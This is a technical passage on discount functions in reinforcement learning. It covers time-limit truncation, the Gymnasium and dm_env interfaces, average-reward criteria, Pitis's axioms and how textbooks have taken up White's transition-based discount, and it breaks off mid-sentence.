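Simulated episodes often stop for a reason unrelated to the task, which is called truncation. For example, a researcher may reset a walking robot after 1,000 steps so that it practises from many positions, although it should ideally walk forever. The data then jumps from the robot's last position to a new starting position, and no single discount is right for that jump.

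We can see this by adding a limit of two steps to the chain, with the policy "always go right". Each episode starts in one of the three states with equal probability. Half of all moves from $s_2$ to $s_3$ then happen on the second step, just before the time limit. Depending on what the program does with these moves, one-step TD learning settles on the following values:

| Treatment of the last move before the limit | $v(s_1)$ | $v(s_2)$ | $v(s_3)$ |
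|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Usual discount, next starting state as $s'$ | −3.75 | −2.75 | −1 |
| Usual discount, true final state as $s'$ | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Program drops the move | −3 | −2 | −1 |

With a discount of 0, the agent wrongly learns that $s_2$ is sometimes one step from the end. If the program has already replaced the final state with the new starting state, the usual discount instead leads the agent to learn that $s_2$ sometimes returns to an earlier part of the chain. Both errors spread to $s_1$.

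When a program cuts an episode short, the best approach is to keep the true final state and use its estimated value with the usual discount. If the program no longer has that state, it can drop the final transition. This is safe when the cutoff depends only on elapsed time. But if the program stops an episode because of what just happened, such as a robot leaving the test area, dropping the transition systematically removes those outcomes from the data.

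Algorithms that use a trace need one more exception for time limits. When a time limit ends an episode, the TD error needs the usual discount so that it includes the value of the final state, but the trace must be cleared before the next episode. TD(λ) uses the same $\gamma_{t+1}$ in the error and, one step later, in the trace, so a program needs a second signal to clear the trace. It must reset $F$ in the same way.

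The error from treating a time limit as a true ending depends on the length of the limit. Suppose a task has a single state and gives a reward of 1 per step forever, with a discount of 0.99, so the correct value is 100. With this error, one-step TD learning settles at about 91 when episodes last 1,000 steps and about 9.2 when they last ten.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) made this problem widely known. It distinguishes tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks where the limit is only a convenience for training. In the first kind, a zero discount at the limit is correct, but the agent has to know how much time is left. Otherwise the episode would sometimes end after a given state and sometimes continue, for no reason the agent could observe.

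In one of their examples, an agent on a grid has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or a goal worth 20, and each move costs 1. They trained three agents with Q-learning:

- An agent that treated the limit as an ending and did not know the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach.
- An agent that knew the time stayed where it was if it could not reach a goal.
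- An agent that used the value of the true final state headed for the goal that was worth most in the long run.

They then tested the last approach, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping, on larger tasks with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. On two simulated walking robots, agents trained with it in 300-step episodes did significantly better than agents trained without it when tested for up to a million steps. With training episodes of only 200 steps, the one-legged hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The method also had a large advantage in an endless task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets.

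Zhang and Sutton found that a large replay buffer, which stores old transitions so that an agent can learn from them again, could badly slow down learning on a grid. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this, but when they used the true final state at each time limit, the size of the buffer hardly mattered. Their explanation is that the agent reaches the time limit in different places as it improves, so the false endings in old data no longer match its current behaviour.

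Pardo and colleagues contrast their method with White's. They keep the discount constant and never show the agent a transition from the end of one partial episode to the start of the next. The two methods are compatible, though. A task can have a discount of 0 where a robot falls and the usual discount where a time limit interrupts it, as long as the program doesn't treat the reset after the time limit as a real transition. Using the final state also requires a reasonable estimate of its value. If every episode in the chain began in $s_1$ with a two-step limit, the agent would never act in $s_3$ and could not learn its value, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

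### What an environment returns

Whether a program can follow these rules depends on what the environment tells it after each step. OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between environments and learning programs, originally returned a single flag called `done`. It was true both when the task ended and when the time ran out. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* shows the change that came with version 0.26 and continues in Gymnasium, Gym's maintained successor. An environment now returns two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and the recommended target is

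$$R+(1-\text{terminated})\,\gamma\,\hat v(S')$$

where the old code had `done` in place of `terminated`. The program still resets the environment if either flag is true. Under the old interface, a careful programmer could find out about a time limit only by looking for an extra entry in a dictionary of additional information.

In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit*, the environment determines when the task terminates, while a separate wrapper counts the steps and reports truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that the last state before a time limit is not terminal, because the environment could continue from it and the agent has no information about the limit.

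DeepMind's library `dm_env` takes a different approach and returns the discount itself. Each step comes with a reward, an observation, a discount between 0 and 1, and a label that marks it as the first, a middle or the last step of a sequence. The label tells the program when the environment will reset, and the discount tells it how much the future counts. The two formats describe the same events as follows:

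| Event | Gymnasium: terminated, truncated | `dm_env`: label, discount |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | false, false | middle, 1 |
| The task ends | true, false | last, 0 |
| Time limit | false, true | last, 1 |
| Soft termination at a subgoal | no standard field | middle, 0.1 |

For ordinary tasks, the choice between Gymnasium and `dm_env` hardly matters. A learning program can turn Gymnasium's termination flag into a discount of $\gamma_c(1-\text{terminated})$, and programs that use `dm_env` tend to multiply the environment's discount by a constant of their own. The choice matters for partial termination, which needs a discount between 0 and 1. A `dm_env` environment can return that number directly, but a Gymnasium environment has to put it in the `info` dictionary, where standard algorithms don't read it.

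Neither interface separates the task from the environment as fully as White proposes. Both return one reward and one ending signal, which suits a single task but not the two tasks in the office example. A programmer can instead ignore these signals and give each learner its own function that computes a reward and a discount from $(s,a,s')$.

The interfaces also differ from White's stream at the end of an episode. In Gymnasium, the last step returns the final observation, and a separate call to `reset` returns the first observation of the next episode. A small layer of code can let an algorithm run in a single loop. After a termination, this layer calls `reset` and passes on the new starting state with a discount of 0. After a truncation, it must first pass on the true final state and then signal the learner to clear its traces. Programs that run many copies of an environment in parallel often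 reset each copy automatically. Depending on the settings, the new starting observation can replace the final one, which then appears in a separate field. A learner that does not read this field makes the error in the second row of the time-limit table.

### Learned continuation predictors

Some agents also have to predict when an episode will end. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a model of its environment and improves its policy on sequences that the model generates. If a robot falls over in one of these sequences, the rewards after the fall should not count. Since the second version, Dreamer's model has therefore included a network that estimates, for each generated state, whether the episode continues. The model learns this from recorded episodes, much as it learns to predict rewards.

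If $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of continuing, the agent uses $\gamma_c\,\hat c$ as its discount. For example, if $\gamma_c = 0.997$ and a robot has a 0.3 probability of falling, which ends the episode, the discount is $0.997\times0.7$, or about 0.70. The agent can use this average without simulating both outcomes, for the same reason that White could replace a random discount with its mean.

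Dreamer's predictor takes a single state, so it is formally a state-based discount. However, that state is the model's internal state, which also summarises earlier observations and actions. It can therefore differ between an agent that has just gone through the exit and one that has just moved left, even if both now see the same thing.

The second version of Dreamer also multiplies the discounts along each imagined sequence and weights its policy updates by the product. A discount of 0 keeps the product at 0 only for the rest of that short sequence, because each new sequence starts with a weight of 1.

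Small errors in the predictor can greatly change value estimates in long tasks. With $\gamma_c=0.997$ and a reward of 1 per step forever, the correct value is about 333. If the predicted chance of continuing is 0.999 when it should be 1, the value falls to about 250. A program that records time limits as endings could cause this error. With a limit of 1,000 steps, one step in every thousand would appear to end the task, and a predictor that doesn't receive the time as an input would learn a continuation probability of 0.999. A learned predictor therefore needs the same distinction between termination and truncation as a hand-written update.

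## What one discount function does not express

White's discount function gives each transition the same discount, at most 1, every time it occurs. Some of the discounts must be below 1, or the return of an endless task may not be finite. Some reasonable objectives don't fit these conditions. Most can still be encoded, but this may need a larger state or detailed knowledge of the environment.

### Endless tasks without discounting

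In an example from Sutton and Barto, customers queue for ten servers and pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 depending on their priority. The agent accepts or rejects the customer at the head of the queue. Each busy server becomes free with probability 0.06 per step. The queue never empties, and a later payment is worth as much as an earlier one, so the natural discount is 1 on every transition. With that discount, every policy that keeps accepting customers has an infinite return, so we can't rank these policies by their returns.

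Sutton and Barto therefore treat such problems as a third setting, alongside the episodic and discounted ones. The agent maximizes its average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\sum_{t=1}^{h}\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_t]=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s)$$

where $d_\pi$ is the policy's stationary distribution. In the queue, their agent's estimate of this average was about 2.31 after two million steps.

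States still have values in this setting, but they are differential values, which add up how far later rewards are above or below the average. Suppose the exit of the three-state chain pays 3 and leads back to $s_1$, while all other moves pay 0. An agent that always goes right averages 1 per step, and the differential values of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are −1, 0 and 1. Starting in $s_3$ is worth 2 more than starting in $s_1$ because the agent is two steps closer to the exit.

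An RL task with a discount of 1 and all rewards lowered by 1 does not fully express this, because the amount to subtract depends on the policy, and an RL task has one reward function for all its policies. The Bellman equation also no longer has a unique solution, since both −1, 0, 1 and 99, 100, 101 satisfy it. Sutton and Barto's algorithm has to keep a running estimate of the average reward, which the RL task does not include.

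### The average-reward identity

An identity that White derives in an appendix seems to offer a way out. It concerns the average of a policy's discounted values, weighted by how often that policy visits each state. For a constant discount, the Bellman equation gives

$$d_\pi^\top v_\pi=d_\pi^\top r_\pi+\gamma\,d_\pi^\top P_\pi v_\pi=\bar r(\pi)+\gamma\,d_\pi^\top v_\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_\pi^\top v_\pi=\frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

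The middle step uses $d_\pi^\top P_\pi=d_\pi^\top$, which holds because one more step leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. In the chain that gives a reward of 3 at the exit, a discount of 0.9 produces values of 8.97, 9.96 and 11.07, which average 10, or $1/(1-0.9)$. With a discount of 0.5, the values are 0.86, 1.71 and 3.43, which average 2.

Sutton and Barto explain the result by adding up the weight each reward receives across all returns. In an endless stream, each reward has full weight in one return, weight $\gamma$ in the return that starts one step earlier, weight $\gamma^2$ in the one before that, and so on. Every reward therefore has the same total weight, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discount has no effect on how this measure ranks policies, so setting it to 0 would give the same ranking.

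The derivation fails for a transition-based discount because $d_\pi^\top P_{\pi,\gamma}$ is generally not a multiple of $d_\pi^\top$. If $\bar\gamma(s')$ is the average discount when the agent arrives in $s'$, the first step becomes

$$d_\pi^\top v_\pi=\bar r(\pi)+\sum_{s'}d_\pi(s')\,\bar\gamma(s')\,v_\pi(s')$$

The sum simplifies as before only if the average discount is the same for every state. In the original chain, with a reward of −1 per step and a discount of 0 at the exit, the average value is −2 for "always go right" and −3.74 for the policy that goes right three times out of four, although both policies have an average reward of −1. White gives the taxi as another case where changing the discount on one transition changes the best policy.

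Rearranging the equation shows what remains of the identity:

$$\bar r(\pi)=\sum_{s'}d_\pi(s')\,\big(1-\bar\gamma(s')\big)\,v_\pi(s')$$

In the chain, only the exit has a discount below 1, so the right-hand side is the share of steps that end an episode times the value of $s_1$. For the policy that sometimes goes left, this is about 0.199 × −5.04, or −1. Huang proved the same relation between average reward and total reward per episode.

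### Why the identity does not pick the policy

White concludes that, with a constant discount, optimizing the return and optimizing the average reward give the same policy. This is correct if the agent maximizes the frequency-weighted average in the identity, but Q-learning and value iteration instead maximize the discounted value over actions in each state separately.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, show the difference with a single fork. Going left pays 1 immediately, and going right pays 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes return to the fork after five steps. At a discount of 0.5, the two policies compare as follows:

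| Policy | Value at the fork | Average value over the states it visits | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always right | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The identity holds in both rows, and the policy that goes right has the higher average. But an agent at the fork would go left, and going left is better from every state because all routes return to the fork. Going right has the higher average only because that policy spends its time in states close to the reward of 2, which the other policy never visits.

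This also undermines White's interpretation of the constant discount in the taxi experiment as an average-reward objective. White computed those policies by iteration, so the identity is no reason to expect them to maximize average reward.

At the fork, going right is better when $2\gamma^4 > 1$, or when the discount is above about 0.841. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that every finite environment has such a critical discount. A single policy is optimal at every discount above it, and that policy also has the best possible average reward. A constant discount can therefore express the average-reward objective if the designer knows how high to set it.

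The critical value is hard to find, even with a complete model. In Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments it was about 0.83 for one small navigation task, and it changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards. Setting the discount very close to 1 to be safe makes learning slow. In the chain that gives a reward of 3 at the exit, a discount of 0.999 gives values of about 999, 1,000 and 1,001. These are the differential values plus 1,000, so a 1% error in an estimate is larger than the differences between the states. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) states the general result that, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, every optimal action value multiplied by $1-\gamma$ converges to the optimal average reward.

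Researchers disagree about whether to use a discount when the objective is average reward. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) approximates the average-reward problem by solving a discounted one with a carefully chosen discount. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) drops the discount. In its experiments, the common choice of 0.99 led to low rewards compared with the optimum, while average-reward algorithms did well.

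Naik and colleagues also object that an optimal discounted policy may not exist when the agent can't represent every policy. The usual definition requires an optimal policy to be best in every state, and the policies the agent can represent may not include one that is. Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B, which look identical to it. One action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the other does the reverse. At a discount of 0.5, always choosing the first action has a value of 1.33 in A and 0.67 in B, while always choosing the second has a value of 0.67 in A and 1.33 in B. Neither policy is better in both states, so the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

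White's formalism partly answers this, because the interest function can specify which states matter more. But if the interest is the same everywhere and the discount is constant, weighting states by how often they are visited leads back to the average reward. Average reward does not solve every problem of approximation either. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that, for methods based on action values, neither the average-reward setting nor the episodic setting guarantees that a local improvement makes the whole policy better.

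### Deadlines and other clocks

The discount also can't depend on how long the agent has been running. Suppose only the first three rewards count, so the reward weights are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A transition that occurs on both the first and third steps would then need a discount of 1 on the first and 0 on the third.

The remedy is to add a clock to the state. Each state $s$ becomes a pair $(s,k)$, where $k$ is the number of steps left. Every move lowers $k$ by 1, except that a move at $k=1$ resets it to 3 and has a discount of 0. All other discounts are 1. For an example, suppose the exit of the three-state chain now pays 5, going left in $s_1$ pays 1, and all other moves pay 0. The optimal values are:

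| Steps left | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Best action in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | left |

With three steps left, the agent in $s_1$ has just enough time to reach the exit. With fewer, it should stay and collect a reward of 1 per step. A policy that depends only on $s$ cannot do both. Dewanto and Gallagher mention a basketball player shooting from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

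The clock triples the number of states here, and a limit of 1,000 steps would turn the taxi's 2,000 states into two million. The amount of data needed can grow much less. The clock runs the same way whatever the agent does, so Q-learning can use one observed move from $s$ to $s'$ to update the values for all three clock settings. If the agent represents states with features, the clock may be a single extra input.

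Putting the deadline in the state also weakens the separation of task from environment that White wanted, because the deadline belongs to the task. Two tasks with different deadlines need different clocks, much as two learners with state-based discounts needed different extra states. A program can keep each clock inside the learner and leave the simulator unchanged, but the policy still needs the clock as an input.

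Hyperbolic discounting is harder to express. In one version, the weights on successive rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The ratios between successive weights are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and a clock that counts upwards could supply these as discounts. But the clock would need infinitely many settings in an endless task. The weights also add up to infinity, so a steady reward of 1 has an infinite return. For this reason Naik and colleagues restrict hyperbolic discounting to episodes of limited length, and the average-reward identity doesn't hold for it either.

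Even where the sums are finite, the clock changes what the model describes. Suppose a person with these weights can have 10 after five steps or 15 after six. The options are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 15/7 = 2.14, so the person plans to wait for the 15. Five steps later, when the person evaluates the options again, taking the 10 is worth 10 and waiting is worth 7.5, so the person changes plans. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) traces the study of such inconsistency to a 1956 paper by Strotz.

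An agent with a clock does not reverse its preference. After five steps its next discount is 6/7, so waiting for the 15 is worth 12.9 and the agent still prefers it. The clock therefore reproduces the person's first evaluation but not the person's habit of starting a new evaluation at every step.

Benthall and Lujan make the discount a variable with its own equation. In one of their examples, a consumer's patience switches at random between two levels and usually stays at one level for a long time. White's random discounts don't cover this case directly, because today's discount helps to predict tomorrow's. Adding the current patience level to the state fixes this and only doubles the number of states.

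Silviu Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* describes a general way to construct states when preferences depend on history. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what comes next. The resulting states are always valid, but there may be uncountably many of them even if the environment has only a few.

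### Discounts above 1

Pitis's main question is what form of discounting follows from rational preferences. The preferences are over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes seven axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility, which guarantee that a utility function $U$ exists and that the agent ranks gambles by their average utility. The other three concern time:

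- If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent ranks plans for the next step onwards in the same way before it takes an action as it does just after, while the outcome is still unknown.
- Following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another has a utility that approaches that of never switching, as $n$ grows.

The result is that there must be functions $R$ and $\Gamma$ such that

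$$U(s,a\Pi)=R(s,a)+\Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The proof is short. By the second of the three axioms about time, the utilities before and after the action rank all later plans in the same way. Two expected-utility functions that agree on every ranking of gambles can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The factor is $\Gamma(s,a)$ and the constant is $R(s,a)$.

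This argument allows the factor to exceed 1. Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983) derived the same equation with the factor limited to at most 1, because they assumed that every conceivable sequence of states and actions has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose $\Gamma(s,a)$ were above 1. The reward for $(s,a)$ would have to be 0, because otherwise repeating $(s,a)$ forever would have no finite utility. Then adding more copies of $(s,a)$ to the front of any sequence with non-zero utility would increase the magnitude of its utility without limit, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded.

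Pitis rejects the assumption about conceivable sequences because some of them can't happen. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to evaluate a game in which a player makes the same pawn move forever. Discounting only has to prevail in the long run, which the last axiom requires. In finite environments, this leads to a spectral-radius condition like the one for White's Bellman equations.

One of Pitis's examples has a discount of 1.2. A walker on a high path receives 25 per step but slips to a lower path half the time, and the lower path is worth 80. The utility of trying to stay on the high path satisfies $U=25+1.2\,(0.5\,U+0.5\times80)$, so $U=182.5$. It is finite because the chance of slipping reduces the factor on $U$ to 0.6. White's discount function doesn't allow a value of 1.2, and a discount above 1 can't be read as a probability of continuing.

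Pitis presents this as justifying a slight generalization of White's formalism. Pitis's version allows values above 1, but it is narrower in that $\Gamma$ doesn't depend on the next state and has to be positive. A zero discount at the exit of the chain breaks the consistency axiom, since the agent in $s_3$ doesn't care what happens after the exit but does care once it is in $s_1$. Pitis represents the end of an episode with a terminal state that repeats forever. The axioms therefore support variable discounts in general, but not hard termination on a transition to a state where the agent still has preferences. A designer can accept this if the task is only one of the things the agent has to do, as in the office example.

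### Can the reward do the same work?

Pitis uses another walk along a cliff to show that a constant discount can misrepresent reasonable preferences. The agent walks along one of three parallel paths and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the same path forever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Jumping down at every opportunity has a utility of 80 from the middle path and 70 from the high path, and waiting one step first lowers each of those two values by 10.

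At a constant discount of 0.9, these last figures determine the rewards. A step along the middle path must give $70-0.9\times80=-2$, and a step along the high path must give $60-0.9\times70=-3$. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −20, and staying on the high path is worth −30. This reverses the intended order, in which the middle path is worth 0 and the high path 50. Changing the discount doesn't help, because the middle path is worth exactly 10 more at any constant discount below 1. With variable discounts, a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path give the intended 50, and a reward of 0 on the middle path gives the intended 0. All the discounts Pitis needs for this example are below 1, so White's function can express it too.

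However, the constant discount does get the best behaviour right, which is to jump down at once. Pitis proves that this is always possible. If $U^*$ is the optimal utility, then for any constant $\gamma$ below 1 the reward

$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(s')\big]$$

gives a task with exactly the same optimal values. Substituting it into the Bellman optimality equation shows why, since the terms with $\gamma$ cancel.

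The same formula works for the original three-state chain. With a constant discount of 0.9, the rewards for going right become −1.2, −1.1 and 1.7, and those for going left become −1.3, −1.3 and −1.2. The optimal values are still −3, −2 and −1, although no transition has a discount of 0. So specifying optimal behaviour alone does not require a variable discount.

But the designer must already know the optimal values to write down these rewards. At $\gamma=0$, the formula sets the reward for each action to its optimal value. The rewards also depend on the transition probabilities, so if the floor became slippery, the designer would have to recalculate all six, whereas "−1 per step until the exit" would still describe the task. The theorem shows that a reward function exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to specify a task separately from its environment.

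The constant-discount version also gives different values to suboptimal policies. For the policy that goes right three times out of four, the values are −6.93, −6.14 and −5.08 instead of −5.04, −3.70 and −1.93. In the cliff example, the difference was large enough to reverse a ranking. This matters because learning agents are rarely optimal, and a designer often has to choose between two imperfect policies.

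### Part of the task or a setting of the solver?

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when it describes something real, such as an interest rate or the chance that a robot breaks down. They call it artificial when researchers add it as part of the solution method, to keep a sum finite or to make an algorithm work better. They note that a constant discount may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the state or action. White's function is well suited to that case.

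Most constant discounts, such as 0.99, look artificial. A constant discount makes value iteration converge, and a lower one reduces the variance of policy gradient estimates. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the discount should ideally come from the task, but that deep reinforcement learning practitioners lower it for stability even when the objective has no discounting. Researchers also usually evaluate the trained agent by its undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps, which would be the wrong score if the discount were part of the objective.

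Sutton and Barto conclude that, for control with approximation in continuing tasks, the discount changes from a parameter of the problem to a parameter of the solution method. But in the fork example, an agent that chooses the best discounted action in each state goes left with a discount of 0.8 and right with a discount of 0.9. Naik and colleagues write that for such algorithms the discount "actually changes the problem being solved".

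Pitis points out that even raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a steady reward by over 10%. Few designers could say which of these discounts matches what they want, which is a good reason not to treat either as part of the task.

By contrast, a discount of 0 at the end of an episode belongs to the task. Nobody tunes it to make learning more stable, and if the exit of the original chain had the same discount as every other transition, the agent would have no reason to go right. The discount in a prediction also belongs to the task, because changing it changes what is being predicted, as with the taxi's collisions.

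It therefore makes sense to write the discount as a product, $\gamma_c\,c(s,a,s')$. The designer sets $c$ to specify which transitions end or partly end the task, and whoever runs the algorithm chooses the constant $\gamma_c$. Programs that multiply the discount from a `dm_env` environment by their own constant already work this way. White's single function gives the correct return for any such product, but it doesn't show who chose which factor.

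Soft termination is the hardest case to assign. If the designer really cares less about what happens after a pickup, the 0.1 belongs in $c$. But White evaluated the taxi by its undiscounted total reward, which makes the 0.1 a tunable setting of the solver.

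## Uptake in textbooks and research

The second edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook came out in 2018, a year after White's paper, and contains a similar unification. In section 12.8, they replace the constant discount with a state-based one, called a "termination function", which gives each state a discount from 0 to 1 that applies when the agent enters it. A formerly terminal state has a discount of 0 and leads to the starting states of the next episode. Episodic tasks and discounted continuing tasks therefore share one definition of the return, although undiscounted continuing tasks still need separate treatment.

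In the three-state chain, this is the encoding with the extra state $s_4$. Sutton and Barto keep the terminal state but treat it like any other state. This loses no expressive power, but it does not separate the task from the environment the way White's formulation does.

The new definition also comes late in the book, in section 12.8, after readers have learned about absorbing states, episodic and continuing tasks, and separate versions of several algorithms. Section 17.1 then uses the termination function to define general value functions.

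The chapter's historical notes credit the work on options and GQ(λ), not White. That is reasonable because the chapter uses a state-based discount, which the Horde paper had already used in 2011. The unification reached the field's standard textbook, but the book doesn't show that White's paper brought it there.

### Newer textbooks

Three more recent texts keep the older division. Murphy separates episodic tasks, which end in an absorbing state, from continual ones, where the average reward replaces the sum. Murphy uses a constant discount even when defining a general value function, which makes the definition narrower than Horde's. With a constant discount, a prediction such as "steps until the next pickup" can't stop at the pickup unless the episode also ends there.

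Murphy describes one method with a varying discount, by Veeriah and colleagues (2019). One network chooses what a second network should predict, and its output includes a cumulant and a discount for each time step. The first network learns to choose predictions that help the agent with its main task, so its discounts aid learning but are not part of that task.

A constant discount also limits the successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives a policy's values for any reward function. In the three-state chain, if the exit leads back to the start, a constant discount of 0.9 makes the counts add up to 10 from every state under every policy, because they include visits in later episodes. With a discount of 0 at the exit and 1 elsewhere, the counts from $s_1$ add up to the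 expected episode length.

Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, lists four kinds of problem: fixed-length, episodic, discounted and average-reward. The discount is again a constant. For some problems, Bista also adds a starting-state distribution and a time horizon to the MDP's definition. In White's formalism, the starting distribution becomes part of the ordinary transitions and, if the state includes the current time step, a zero discount replaces the horizon.

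Bista's running example, in which drones provide wireless coverage, shows why the difference can matter. Bista puts the end of simulation time, an empty battery and a completed mission in one list of ways an episode can end. A designer who sets a discount for each transition must decide which of these are real endings and which, like the simulation's time limit, only interrupt data collection.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, also use a constant discount and put it in the same tuple as the transition probabilities. They describe the value functions as the unique solutions to the Bellman equations, but they also allow a discount of 1. In an absorbing state with a reward of 0, the equation then becomes $v=v$, so any value solves it. A note elsewhere in the chapter fixes this by requiring terminal states to have a value of zero. With a discount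 of 0 on the exit, the equation gives the right value without this rule.

Introductory texts have a practical reason to keep the constant, since a constant discount and a termination flag are enough for ordinary tasks.

### Varying discounts in economics

Economists vary the discount to describe how patient people are, not to mark the end of an episode. Benthall and Lujan cite the example of Krusell and Smith, who let patience differ between households to explain why wealth is so concentrated. In Krusell and Smith's model, more patient households accumulate more wealth in the long run. Economists also model patience that changes over time and study how varying discounts affect asset prices.

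Some of these models allow discounts above 1, so economists need a condition that keeps total values finite. Stachurski and Zhang gave one in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*. Benthall and Lujan summarise it as a discount that is below 1 on average in the long run, but the ordinary average is not enough to determine whether total values are finite.

Suppose a person receives an income of 1 every year. The discount on the following years is 0.90 in an impatient year and 1.05 in a patient one. Each year, the person's patience stays the same with probability $p$ and otherwise switches. The person is patient half the time in the long run, so the average discount is 0.975 for every $p$ below 1. The value of the income nevertheless depends strongly on $p$:

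| $p$ | Spectral radius | Value in an impatient year | Value in a patient year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 37 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 145 | 295 |
| 0.95 | 1.013 | infinite | infinite |

The discounts multiply along a path, so ten patient years in a row multiply all later income by $1.05^{10}$, or about 1.63. The condition therefore has to limit how fast the average product of discounts grows. It does this by requiring a spectral radius below 1, as White's Bellman equation does.

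White's discounts never exceed 1, so the product can't grow in this way. The economists' theory is more general than White needs for endings and subgoals.

For a textbook treatment of control with White's form of discount, a reader can turn to Sargent and Stachurski's *Dynamic Programming* (2024).

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Laibson proposed in economics, also doesn't fit White's definition, for the same reason as hyperbolic discounting. It gives successive years the weights $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2, \ldots$. With $\beta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.95$, the first four weights are 1, 0.665, 0.632 and 0.600. The discount is 0.665 for the step from this year to the next and 0.95 for every later step. But a year from now, the person will apply 0.665 to a step that has a discount of 0.95 today. Benthall and Lujan report that people with such preferences save too little by the standard of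 a constant discount, even if they foresee their own impatience.

### Research that uses the full definition

Patterson and colleagues define the discount as a function of the whole transition and credit White with making absorbing states unnecessary. Their own subject is how to choose the best estimate when a learner can't represent the true values.

The true values have a Bellman error, or average TD error, of 0 in every state. If no available estimate achieves this, the learner needs a rule for trading off errors in different states. It can minimize the mean squared Bellman error or the projected Bellman error, which counts only the part of the Bellman error that the learner's features can represent. Researchers had mostly defined the projected error for estimates that are weighted sums of features.

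Patterson and colleagues derive both objectives from one formula, which also works for neural networks:

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \sum_s d(s)\Big[\,2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid s]\,h(s)-h(s)^2\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the TD error, $d(s)$ is the weight of state $s$, and $h$ is a second function that the learner fits. If $h$ can be any function, the best choice is $h(s)=\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid s]$, and the formula becomes the mean squared Bellman error. If $h$ must be a weighted sum of the features used in the value estimate, the formula becomes the projected Bellman error.

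The three-state chain under "always go right" shows the difference when a single number $w$ is the estimate for all three states. The TD errors are −1, −1 and $-1-w$. If $h$ can be any function, the best estimate is $w=-1$, which makes the third TD error zero. If $h$ must also be a single number, the best estimate is $w=-3$, which makes the average TD error zero and is also the estimate that TD learning settles on. The two estimates have the same root-mean-square value error.

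Emphatic weights change the second estimate to −2, as they do in emphatic TD. Patterson and colleagues find in experiments that emphatic weights can greatly improve the solution. They also cite White and earlier work by Hallak and colleagues for the result that such weights can limit the error in off-policy learning.

This calculation depends on the zero discount at the exit. If every discount were 1, all three errors would be −1 for any $w$, and neither method could determine an estimate. But the formula needs only one discount per step, which can come from either the state or the whole transition. Using the extra state $s_4$, with the same features as $s_1$, would leave the three errors unchanged and add an error of 0 for $s_4$. White's general form is therefore a notational convenience in defining this objective.

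The actor–critic method of Graves and colleagues needs the general form because the interest in $s_1$ depends on whether the agent arrived by the exit or by a move to the left. A state-based discount on the original three states cannot distinguish these arrivals. White's taxi collisions need the general form for the same reason.

White co-authored both papers, so they are weak evidence of wider adoption. Outside this group, Huang and Pitis discuss White's proposal, but Huang chooses a state-based discount, and Pitis derives one that depends on the state and action.

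The idea of treating episodes as one stream of experience has therefore found more support than the specific function $\gamma(s,a,s')$. White's paper was only one of several sources for the single-stream idea.

### Discounts that a network learns

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues presented AdaGamma, a method that learns the discount instead of having the designer set it. Researchers often lower a constant discount to make learning more stable, but this makes the agent more short-sighted. AdaGamma makes this trade-off separately in each state.

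Wang and colleagues use a discount, $\gamma_\phi(s)$, that depends on the state the agent is leaving, not on the one it enters. They cite Wei and Guo (2011) and Yoshida, Uchibe and Doya (2013) on state-dependent discounts, as well as Pitis and Naik et al., but they do not cite White.

They tested AdaGamma mainly with soft actor–critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. Leaving out this bonus, the learning target is

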